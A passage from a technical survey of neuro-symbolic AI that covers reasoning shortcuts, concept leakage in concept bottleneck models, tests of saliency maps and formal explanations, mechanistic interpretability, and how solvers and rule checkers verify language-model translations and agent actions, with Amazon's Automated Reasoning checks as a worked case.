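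The 2023 experiments tested this with three pairs of digits. All three methods had a concept score of 0.0 when they learned only sums, between 37.6 and 78.1 when they learned only products, and between 98.3 and 99.8 when they learned both. In the driving example, training on the ambulance's decisions leaves 4,095 shortcuts, but all of them report pedestrians correctly. They misreport only green lights, or red lights when a pedestrian is also present. A remedy that fixes the concept people care about can be more useful than one that leaves fewer shortcuts.

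**Prototypes** reduce the amount of labelling needed. Developers choose a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network computes their average position in its internal representation. It then classifies a new image by its distance from each average. *Right for the Right Reasons* shows that this greatly reduces the number of definite shortcuts if the concepts form clusters in that representation. According to Marconato and colleagues, one labelled prototype per concept can then reduce them as much as full supervision does. In the tests they list, prototypes removed all the shortcuts on digit sums and on two tasks with images of simple geometric shapes. The method fell short on dashcam images, possibly because pedestrians vary more than digits do. For example, someone half hidden behind a van at night may be closer to the van's cluster than to the pedestrians'.

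**Reconstruction** needs no labels. A second network is trained to recreate the image from the concepts, which is impossible if the extractor gives the same output for a pedestrian and a red light. This rules out merged concepts but not swapped ones. The wrong reading of the digits as 4, 1, 3 and 6 is still possible, because the four digits still get four different names. Dashcam images are also much harder to recreate than digits, and the second network may need each object's location.

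**Reading each concept separately** leaves the fewest shortcuts of any remedy in the table that needs no concept labels. If "red light" can only depend on whether there is a red light, and "pedestrian" only on whether there is a pedestrian, the three remaining shortcuts all concern the green light, which K does not use. But this assumes that the traffic light and the person have already been separated. In digit sums, each digit comes as its own image. For a street scene, developers need hand-drawn boxes or another network to find the objects, and that network makes its own errors.

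Combining remedies can help, as in the even and odd digits example, but some remedies conflict. For example, smoothing keeps the extractor from assigning very high confidence to its concepts, while concept supervision trains it to do so.

### Finding shortcuts before and after training

The formula does not include a trained network, so engineers can look for shortcuts before they train one. Listing every remapping is practical only for the smallest tasks, since three yes-or-no concepts already allow 8⁸, or about 16.8 million. The countrss tool in rsbench instead writes the conditions on α as a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions. The estimate is close to the true number with high probability. To keep the logical formula manageable, countrss assumes that the extractor processes separate objects separately. A low count is therefore weaker evidence about a network that reads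 the whole dashcam image at once.

Takemura and colleagues ask only whether a shortcut exists. They use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds every solution that satisfies a set of rules. Engineers enter the constraints, exclude the intended reading and have the solver search for another. If it finds none, this proves that the intended reading is the only one. However, deciding whether the reading is unique is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

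Simpler checks, such as testing whether the rules still hold after swapping any two concepts, can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three symbols that stand for 0, 1 and 2. The second symbol must be one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks these rules, but reading 0, 1, 2 as 1, 2, 0 satisfies them.

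The proof also depends on which readings the search allows. By default, it considers only one-to-one readings, in which no two symbols get the same name. One of the paper's examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The correct reading is the only one-to-one reading that fits these sums. But a network could read both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The shortcut in the ambulance table also merges two concepts, so engineers who want to exclude it should use the option that searches all readings.

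If the search finds shortcuts, a few well-chosen labels may be enough to remove them. In another of the paper's examples, four symbols stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do too. Eight one-to-one readings fit these rules. Labelling the first symbol as 0 leaves two readings, and also labelling the second as 1 leaves only one. In harder cases, someone may have to label every symbol on which the readings disagree.

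After training, the best test is to compare the extractor's concepts with labelled images. Without labels, engineers can train several systems and check whether their concepts agree, as they must if no shortcuts exist and each system fits the outputs perfectly. Disagreement therefore reveals a problem, but systems that agree may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Systems that signal doubt

Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems tend to assign high confidence to their concepts even when those concepts are wrong. When engineers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to lower the system's confidence in the concepts that the shortcut affects.

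A method called bears trains several extractors, usually 5 to 10, and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. In the driving example, one might label every red light or pedestrian "red light only", and another might label them all "pedestrian only". Averaging these two gives an image of a red light a probability of 0.5 for each label. P(stop) is still 1, but the even split shows that the concept responsible is uncertain. If nothing in the task made green lights ambiguous, the extractors would give the same output for them, and confidence in that concept would stay high. Marconato and colleagues report that bears identifies the ambiguous concepts better than other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty.

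A single extractor often can't do this, because many systems treat the concepts as independent once the image is given. If "red light" and "pedestrian" each have an independent probability of 0.5, the system also gives 0.25 to "neither", and

P(stop) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Training penalises the missing 0.25, and the system can bring P(stop) to 1 only by becoming certain of at least one concept, right or wrong. For XOR, expressing the same doubt would reduce the probability of the correct output to 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for most rules, the independence assumption prevents a system from representing its uncertainty about shortcuts.

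Marra and colleagues object to treating this as a limitation of neuro-symbolic AI in general, because the result applies only where developers impose independence. Even DeepProbLog, whose basic random choices are independent, can express dependent concepts through its rules. For example, an engineer could have the network choose among "neither", "red light only", "pedestrian only" and "both", and derive the two concepts from that one choice. The network could then assign 0.5 each to "red light only" and "pedestrian only" and keep P(stop) at 1.

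The objection is right about what the theorem covers and doesn't contradict it. The practical difficulty is that developers assume independence because it makes inference faster. Treating the concepts as a single choice among all their combinations is easy with two concepts, but with 21 that choice would have about 2.1 million options.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in 2026, are designed to avoid this trade-off. They start with every concept hidden and reveal the values in steps. The concepts are independent within each step, so existing fast methods still work, but each step depends on the values already revealed. If the model first reveals "red light", it can then make "pedestrian" improbable, and vice versa. According to Marconato and colleagues, these models match or outperform bears on how well confidence reflects accuracy and on concept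 accuracy under unfamiliar conditions. They also need only one extractor.

A system's uncertainty doesn't correct its concepts, but people can use it to find where labels would help most. Marconato and colleagues describe experiments in which people were asked to label the concepts bears was least certain about. This improved the concepts with fewer labels than using an ordinary system's confidence to choose what to label. Until someone supplies those labels, an ambulance with such an extractor would give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 at every red light. With a cautious threshold, it would stop each time, which protects pedestrians but defeats the purpose of letting it cross red lights.

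## What else prevents a guarantee on explanations of the neural component?

Removing every reasoning shortcut would ensure that the concept "pedestrian" refers to pedestrians, but the explanation of a decision could still be false or incomplete. The extractor passes on probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and a probability can carry information that its concept's name doesn't cover. A decision may also depend on something the system has no concept for. Even if the probabilities are good, they don't explain how the network computed them from the pixels.

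### Probabilities that carry extra information

Suppose the training data for the driving system include flooded roads where drivers stopped. K covers only red lights and pedestrians, so the true concepts cannot account for these stops. The extractor might learn to output the following.

| Road | Red light, pedestrian | Rounded | P(stop) | Output | Output from rounded concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
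| clear | 0.1, 0.1 | no, no | 0.19 | go | go |
| flooded | 0.4, 0.4 | no, no | 0.64 | stop | go |

Every concept probability rounds to the correct value, so a test of concept accuracy would not detect the problem. But the car stops for the flood because the extractor encodes the flood in intermediate concept probabilities, which researchers call concept leakage. The inference layer's explanation is that there is probably a red light or a pedestrian, which is false. If someone sees that there is no red light and corrects that concept to 0, P(stop) falls to 0.4 and the car drives into the water.

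Training can reward this behaviour. Suppose developers penalise the network by −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer, for each concept and for the output. On a flooded road, raising the network's probability that each of the two concepts is present from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 0.81 to the concept penalties but lowers the output penalty by 1.21. With equal weights, the total falls by 0.40. Weighting the concept penalties more heavily reduces the incentive to leak.

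If the final step is learned, as in many concept bottleneck models, the code can be subtler. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez describe an animal classifier whose concepts, "fur" and "tail", cannot distinguish cats from dogs. The extractor can rate "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the final step can learn to tell the animals apart by comparing the two ratings.

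*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a definition that makes leakage measurable:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c stands for the rounded concepts, ĉ for the probabilities, and H for the remaining uncertainty about the output y, in bits. If half the roads in the data were clear and half were flooded, the rounded concepts would leave one bit of uncertainty. The probabilities would remove it, so the leakage would be one bit.

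### How researchers found and measured leakage

Leakage can occur even when the extractor has no incentive to encode extra information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an extractor to recognise fours and fives, using handwritten digits that included neither. After that training was finished, they trained a second network to tell from the two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. They expected an accuracy of 50 per cent, since the true concepts are always "no" and therefore useless for this task, but the second network reached 69 per cent. It could do so because the probability of a four depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, which also reveals something about the image's general shape.

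A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how often the model scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The true values of the two labelled concepts allow a result of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Adding an unlabelled slot for the third concept didn't solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably learn that concept and the labelled slots still carried information about one another.

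*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares architectures and reports two scores, both of which are zero if the predicted concepts carry no more information than the true ones.

| Architecture | Extra information about the output | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
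| energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The scores come from a single training run of each architecture. The energy-based model looks best only because it predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its decisions, even if they are clean.

A different measure gives nearly the opposite result. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) estimates how much a model's internal representation reveals about facts that are relevant to the task but outside its concept list. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, the energy-based model removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about such facts, compared with 18 per cent for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 46 per cent for a network with no concepts. Engineers who want evidence against leakage therefore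 need to check what a score measures and whether the model uses its concepts.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler check, training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second does better, the predictions must contain information that the true concepts don't.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, made a similar comparison on the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Classifiers given the true concepts identified at most 37.5 per cent of the birds correctly, while widely used models report over 70 per cent. This is not a strict limit, because the yes-or-no labels, which came from a single crowd worker per photograph, contain mistakes and miss shades of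 colour or shape that a model can pick up. But they also found that the displayed concept scores were not enough to reconstruct the predictions of concept embedding models, which represent each concept internally by a list of numbers. The missing information was in those internal numbers, which users never see.

### What hard concepts cost

The obvious remedy is to pass on only hard concepts, whose values are either 0 or 1. The comparison by Almudévar and colleagues includes two designs that do this. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

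| Dataset | Ordinary concept bottleneck | Hard concepts, autoregressive | Hard concepts, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm holding an object) | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 73.8 | 68.9 | 62.3 |
| CUB (birds) | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1 | 89.9 | 91.8 |

The two designs differ in how they represent dependencies between concepts. Accuracy collapsed on the first two datasets partly because the researchers left out facts that the task needed and kept concepts that reveal little about the answer. Almost all of the original accuracy there must have come from outside the named concepts. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a drop shouldn't count against a model, because it shows that the model has stopped relying on unnamed information. That is a fair point about explanations, but the drop still makes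 a car worse at stopping for floods.

The small drop in accuracy on CUB offers limited reassurance because developers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match what annotators saw in the individual photograph only 82 per cent of the time. A model can score 100 per cent on them by recognising the species and looking up its typical concepts, including a leg colour that isn't visible in the photograph. The models in the table predicted about 96 per cent of the CUB concepts correctly, which suggests that they learned from such labels.

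Rounding each concept's probability to yes or no doesn't prevent this. Eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of the 200 species in CUB its own code, and models for CUB typically use 112. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard (yes-or-no) concepts captured more about handwritten digits than one would expect. Hard concepts guarantee that no information passes through the size of a probability, but the pattern of yeses and noes can still carry information beyond what the concepts' names say.

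Another option is to penalise leakage during training. At its strongest setting, Almudévar and colleagues' method cut measured task-relevant leakage on MPI3D from 28.1 per cent to zero, but accuracy fell to 24.9 per cent, about the same as with hard concepts. On the bird photographs, leakage fell only from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent.

### When the vocabulary is incomplete

Engineers could fix the flooded road by adding a "flooded road" concept and a rule for it, but they can't list every reason to stop in advance. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score to show how much is missing:

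C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the information that the concepts provide about the correct output, and the denominator is the information that the concepts and the image provide together. Suppose 100 images show 50 clear roads, 40 with a red light or a pedestrian, and 10 flooded roads. The concepts alone lead to the right decision on 90 images, but C is only 0.61 because the car can't tell from the concepts which of the 60 roads without a red light or pedestrian are flooded.

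Developers can restore the lost accuracy with a side channel, a set of extra, unnamed signals that go directly to the final step. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model without a side channel identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, and one with 500 unnamed signals identified 73.3 per cent. The two predicted the concepts about equally well.

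Researchers disagree somewhat about how side channels affect corrections. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), side channels sacrifice both interpretability and people's ability to intervene, whereas Havasi and colleagues report that their side channel left interventions unharmed. Espinosa Zarlenga's results suggest that the effect depends on training. Correcting the concepts of a model with a large side channel barely changed its answers after ordinary training, but improved them substantially when training included a penalty for wrong answers with every concept set to its true value.

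Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it supplies information the concepts miss and leaves each concept's own information in the part a person can edit. As evidence that such a model still relies on its concepts, the paper compares the five signals with the largest weights for each species. Models with and without a side channel shared an average of 4.3 of these signals. Two copies of the model without a side channel, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Without the added penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

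This is good evidence that the concepts keep their role in general, but it doesn't show what the 500 other signals contributed to a particular decision. They presumably changed the answer for at least a quarter of the birds, since accuracy differs by that much. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a model without a side channel explains no more and is less accurate, which seems right for identifying birds.

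For a car, the safety guarantee depends on what the side channel is allowed to do. The proof that the output obeys K no longer holds if the side channel can turn "stop" into "go". But if it can only turn "go" into "stop", the car still stops for every red light or pedestrian that the extractor reports, however opaque the side channel is. The explanation can also be accurate, because the design by Havasi and colleagues can make predictions without its side channel. Engineers could run it both ways and record "stop, for a reason outside the vocabulary" whenever the two answers differ. Someone reading that record wouldn't learn about the flood, but would know not to look for a pedestrian.

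### Testing heat maps

Attribution methods can produce conflicting heat maps even when they all work correctly, because they measure different things. Suppose a junction has two red lamps, and the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. A method that hides one region at a time gives each lamp a score of 0 and produces a blank map, because the other lamp keeps the probability at 0.9. SHAP highlights both lamps, giving each a score of 0.4, the average of the 0.8 increase in probability if that lamp is revealed first and the increase of 0 if it is revealed second. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that such conflicts were common in practice and that people had no principled way to resolve them.

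More worryingly, a saliency map may hardly depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the higher layers, which are nearest the output. A map that explains the trained network should change when its weights do. Maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in any image. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test.

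Later work weakened these conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks had confounded the results, so some of the failures might not be the fault of the methods. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative, noise-like maps can easily score well on such tests. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the pattern of strong and weak signals intact, so even a good map should change only partly. A failed test is still a reason for suspicion, but a pass is only weak evidence that an explanation method is sound.

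A more direct test is to hide the relevant part of the image and see whether the concept score changes. Saralajew and colleagues hid parts of birds and found that a concept embedding model's scores barely changed. They cite other studies with similar results. In one, masking a region changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the region was relevant. In another, the scores kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value when the concept's region was deleted. A model can therefore predict a concept correctly on nearly every test image while relying on evidence that a person wouldn't accept.

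Developers can also design the network so that the location of its evidence is known. Saralajew and colleagues restricted their network so that each concept score came from a single patch, at most 33 pixels wide. The accuracy they could recover from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent, close to what the true concepts support. But when every bird of a species had the same labels, the network scored concepts about the body, wings and tail from patches on the head, so the evidence came from the wrong place even though its location was known exactly.

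### The size and cost of proved explanations

Formal explanations avoid disputes of this kind because a verifier proves that the chosen pixels are sufficient for the concept, but the proof takes a lot of computation. To find a set from which no pixel can be dropped, a program typically makes one verification query per pixel, and each query is itself a hard problem. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ordinary multilayer networks, which roughly means a hard search in which checking each candidate is also a hard search.

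Manginas and colleagues verified dashcam frames of 76,800 pixels, and each check took about 0.09 seconds. At one check per pixel, explaining a single frame would take nearly two hours. An exact solver averaged 314 seconds per query on their small digit network, so explaining even a 784-pixel digit would take almost three days.

Recent methods reduce the computation needed by simplifying the network or the proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a much smaller network, built so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. It then refines the small network step by step until the explanation is minimal. Engineers can stop early and get an explanation that is proved sufficient but includes more pixels than necessary.

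*FAME* (2026) relies on abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes bound propagation. If the bounds are too loose to prove that a pixel is irrelevant, the program must keep it, so the explanation remains sufficient but gets larger. The method also limits how far the explanation can be from a truly minimal one, partly by using adversarial attacks to find pixels that cannot be released. *FAME* reports the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods become intractable. This is progress, but CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and a dashcam frame of 240 by 320 has 75 times as many pixels.

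Even a proof that takes little compute could be hard to use. In the experiments by Paul and colleagues, formal explanations covered about 10 to 18 per cent of the pixels. A tenth of a dashcam frame is 7,680 pixels, and the proof doesn't show which property of those pixels matters. A tighter limit on changes to the other pixels can make the explanation smaller, but not necessarily more useful. If the limit is so tight that the network is provably robust on the whole image, no pixel needs to be fixed and the minimal explanation is empty.

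### Reverse-engineering the network

Heat maps and sufficient pixels show what a network responds to, but not how it computes the response. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer that computation. Marra and colleagues suggest it as a complement to explanations from the inference layer. They mention identifying circuits, which are groups of connected components that together perform a recognisable task, and training a replacement model, which imitates the network using parts that are easier to interpret. In a red light extractor, researchers might hope to find one component that detects bright discs, another that detects red, and a third that combines them.

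The best-known work of this kind is on language models, the networks behind chatbots. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a replacement model made of features, units that each respond to a fairly narrow kind of input. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced other features and the output. Their largest replacement model predicted the same next piece of text as the original about half the time.

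The researchers added correction terms to reproduce the original model's computation exactly on a single prompt, but these terms have no interpretation. The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model attends to, so they don't explain why it attends to those words. In a companion paper, the team estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are not typical.

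Researchers can test a graph by suppressing a feature in the original network and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This is better evidence than a heat map that merely looks plausible, because it tests a causal claim. But passing the test doesn't prove the graph is correct, because the test covers only the interventions and inputs tried, and a different mechanism could have produced the same responses.

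Reverse-engineering can contribute to proofs, though only tiny networks have been shown to allow this so far. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used their understanding of very small networks, trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. A better understanding led to tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of each network they couldn't explain. A proof has to allow for the worst case in that part, and these worst cases accumulate from one step to the next. The correction terms in circuit tracing would probably cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

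### What can be proved, and what can only be measured

The table sorts the properties that someone might want from an explanation by the evidence available for them.

| Property | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| the stated reason follows from K and the concept values | proof |
| the final step uses nothing except yes-or-no concepts | proof, from the design |
| a concept score depends only on a given patch | proof, from the design |
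| the chosen pixels are sufficient, within a stated limit on changes | proof, for small networks and images |
| the probabilities carry no extra information | measurement, with scores that can conflict |
| the concepts contain what the decision needs | measurement, from labelled data |
| a concept score responds when its object is hidden | measurement, on altered images |
| a replacement model behaves like the original | measurement, on tested inputs |
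| a heat map shows the real reason | no agreed test |
| a circuit description leaves out nothing important | no agreed test |
| the network uses a concept as an expert would | no agreed test |

Engineers can sometimes change the design so that they can prove a property they could otherwise only measure. For example, hard concepts let them prove that no information leaks through probabilities, and small patches let them prove where the evidence is located. Both changes can reduce accuracy, and neither proves that the concept has the right meaning.

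The problems in the last rows are harder to solve. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that because interpretability has no agreed, measurable definition, many claims that leakage reduces it are unfalsifiable. The same objection applies to claims that a system is interpretable by design. It applies less to narrower claims, such as that the car's final step received "no" for both concepts. Engineers can check that claim even if the road was in fact flooded.

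## What can be guaranteed and explained when the neural component is a language model?

A language model can replace the concept extractor. The raw input is then text instead of an image, and the symbols are logical formulas, program code or proposed actions. A symbolic component can check these exactly, just as it can check the driving system's concepts against K. But the guarantee covers only the step that engineers choose to check.

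### What each design guarantees

In the most common design, the language model translates a problem from ordinary language into logic (formalisation), and a solver does the reasoning. The guarantee covers the solver's reasoning. If the solver reports that a customer is owed a refund, this follows from the formulas it received. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* that this does not certify that the formulas represent the original text.

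A model can also write a proof and submit it to a proof checker, as AlphaProof does with Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so a bad guess by the network wastes time but does not produce a false theorem. This guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to write that statement correctly. When AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people had translated the problems into formal language by hand. Such translations are easy to get wrong. For example, Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so the obvious translation of "n − 1 is less than n" is false when n is 0.

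*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary software. An agent translates a program into the language of an established verifier and proposes lemmas, and the verifier checks each proposal. The paper warns against calling this end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally confirmed all the translations or the description of the program's environment.

Constrained generation checks a language model's output as the model writes it. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. A constrained generator sets a token's probability to zero if no permitted output could continue with it. If the constraint is a grammar, every finished output has the right form. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from form to meaning. It analyses the set of programs that could still result from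 adding a token, and excludes the token if none of them would have the required property. Nagy and colleagues used it to enforce equivalence to a reference program and type safety, which rules out errors such as adding a number to a name.

Here the guarantee covers the form or a property of the output, but not the choice among permitted outputs. Suppose a model has to classify a contamination report from a drug factory as minor, major or critical. Without constraints, it would write "This is critical" with probability 0.85, "minor" with 0.10 and "critical" with 0.05. If the grammar allows only a bare label, it excludes the first answer, and the other two rescale to 0.67 for "minor" and 0.33 for "critical". The output is now always a valid label, but the probability that the model classifies the report as critical has fallen from 0.90 to 0.33.

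Finally, a rule checker can review an agent's proposed actions, much as a shield does for a car. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call, such as a request to issue a payment, against a human-reviewed policy, the current state and earlier actions. The guarantee covers the decision to admit the call. It assumes that the formal policy is right and the facts about the state can be trusted.

Rombach and colleagues would go further and let a formal model of the business process determine which actions are available at each point. The agent could then no longer skip an approval or perform steps in the wrong order, but it could still label a critical contamination "minor". They describe a trade-off between what a check can catch and what a program can verify. Software can easily verify that a label has the right format, but this catches little. Checking that a corrective action addresses the root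 cause would catch much more, but formal methods alone cannot do it.

### A correct proof of a wrong answer

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a commercial service from Amazon that formalises company policies and checks chatbot answers against them. Their example is a park with these rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season.
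- Seniors get 40 per cent off, but any discount carries a $10 fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting price in credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells credits in fives. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25 per cent.
- A tax of 10 per cent applies to what the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. A language model translates this into three facts (senior, low season, a budget of 35.40) and a claim (she cannot enter). To test the claim, the solver combines the rules and facts with the opposite, "she can enter", and looks for a contradiction. A contradiction would prove the claim. There isn't one, because the solver finds a way for her to get in:

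without credits: (50 × 0.75 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.1 = 35.75

price with credits: 50 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 10 = 38.125

cost with 15 credits: (38.125 − 15 + 15 × 0.60) × 1.1 = 35.34

The solver therefore reports that the chatbot's answer is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it, and gives one case where she gets in and one where she doesn't. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 directly, both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

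If the model that formalised the policy misread "1 credit for 1 dollar" as the price of a credit, credits would save nothing and the cheapest way to enter would cost $35.75. "She can enter" would then contradict the formalised rules, so the solver would wrongly conclude that she cannot, even though every step of its proof would be correct.

To guard against mistranslation, Amazon's service has three language models translate each question and answer, and uses a solver to compare the translations. This check would not catch this error, because all three models translate into the vocabulary of the same formal policy. Their translations could agree while the solver applied the wrong price.

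### Errors that don't change the verdict

Some translation errors are even harder to notice because the answer is still right. If a model writes "at least 65" where the policy says "over 65", a 70-year-old still gets the correct price. The error affects only people aged exactly 65. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, since the wrong meaning fits every output anyone has checked.

Singh and colleagues call such errors verdict-preserving unfaithfulness. They used a solver to test whether language models' translations and the reference versions implied each other. Of 950 translations of 197 problems, 260 ran and gave the expected verdict but were not equivalent to the reference. The test excluded translations that failed to run, so these figures do not give an overall error rate. It also counted reasonable alternative readings of ambiguous texts as errors.

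A method that uses only the verdict cannot distinguish a faithful translation from an unfaithful one with the same verdict. Methods that also use the text can do better. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to judge translations, and it ranked a faithful translation above an unfaithful one 96 per cent of the time. Voting among five translation attempts achieved 86 per cent. On a smaller test, translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original achieved 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

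The trained judge was less reliable on unfamiliar styles of problem, where its score ranged from 64 to 96 per cent. On a set of disputed cases, its agreement with the reference formula was 91 per cent, but its agreement with a panel of other language models' interpretations of the text was only 68 per cent. Equivalence to a reference is therefore an imperfect substitute for the intended meaning. Because the judge is a neural network, its approval is evidence that a formula is correct but does not guarantee it.

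### How accurate are the translations?

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, made the translate-and-solve design popular. Logic-LM reported an average improvement of 18.4 per cent over language models that reasoned step by step in words. On the ProofWriter dataset, LINC used a fairly small open model and beat GPT-4, which reasoned in words, by 10 percentage points. These comparisons measured final answers, so they don't show how often the translations were faithful.

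*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows the now common practice of separating translations that fail to run from those that run but give the wrong answer. Small slips can cause either problem. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another; a solver treats the two words as unrelated. Models also drop words such as "all" or invent premises.

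For mathematics, *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often translations into Lean compile, meaning that Lean accepts them as well-formed, and how often they are also faithful to the original. Of the translations by the paper's own agent, 87.2 per cent compiled and 57.7 per cent were also judged faithful. Across eight systems, the gap between the two rates ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The grader was a language model that sometimes rejected good translations. According to human labels, real errors accounted for 23.8 points of the agent's 29.5-point gap, which suggests that about 63 per cent of its translations were faithful.

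Feedback from Lean helped the agent more than any other tool, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled because of it were not judged faithful. One likely reason is that error messages help a model make a statement compile, and a statement can compile without matching the text.

These figures may understate what the best models can do. The grader was GPT-5.2, and for two models released after it, a review classified only 4 of 54 rejections as translation errors. For those two models, the grader seems to be the weaker part of the experiment.

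### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the most prominent commercial test of this approach. AWS made it generally available in August 2025. In its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

An and colleagues give more informative figures. They took questions and answers about 59 documents and made some of the answers wrong, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran 563 cases three times each, giving 1,689 decisions, using policies that no person had corrected. The table compares the service with LINC, Logic-LM and language models that read the document and judged the answer directly.

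| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved (%) | Approvals that were right (%) | "Soundness" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 10 | 14.9 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 | 28.0 | 92.2 | 98.4 |
| LINC | 1 | 6.6 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Logic-LM | 33 | 18.6 | 86.4 | 98.0 |
| Language model, three judgements must agree | 30 | 32.4 | 92.4 | 98.2 |
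| Language model, one judgement with extended reasoning | 49 | 55.0 | 92.7 | 97.1 |

In logic, a sound system never proves anything false. An and colleagues use "soundness" for something weaker, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals:

1 − 10 / 1,689 = 0.994

A service that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. Amazon's service approved about 11 per cent of the answers it checked, and roughly one in 18 of those approvals was wrong. It failed to approve 85 per cent of the correct answers. Its accuracy on this test, in the usual sense of the share of cases classified correctly, was 42.4 per cent.

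Much of the service's lead in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. Randomly discarding half the approvals from the language model that had to reach the same judgement three times would leave about 15 wrong approvals and 183 correct ones. Its soundness would then be 99.1 per cent, above Amazon's target of 99, and it would still approve slightly more correct answers than Amazon's service does. The formal method does have some advantage. Randomly discarding enough of the language model's approvals to match the service's number of correct ones would leave about 14 wrong approvals, compared with the service's 10.

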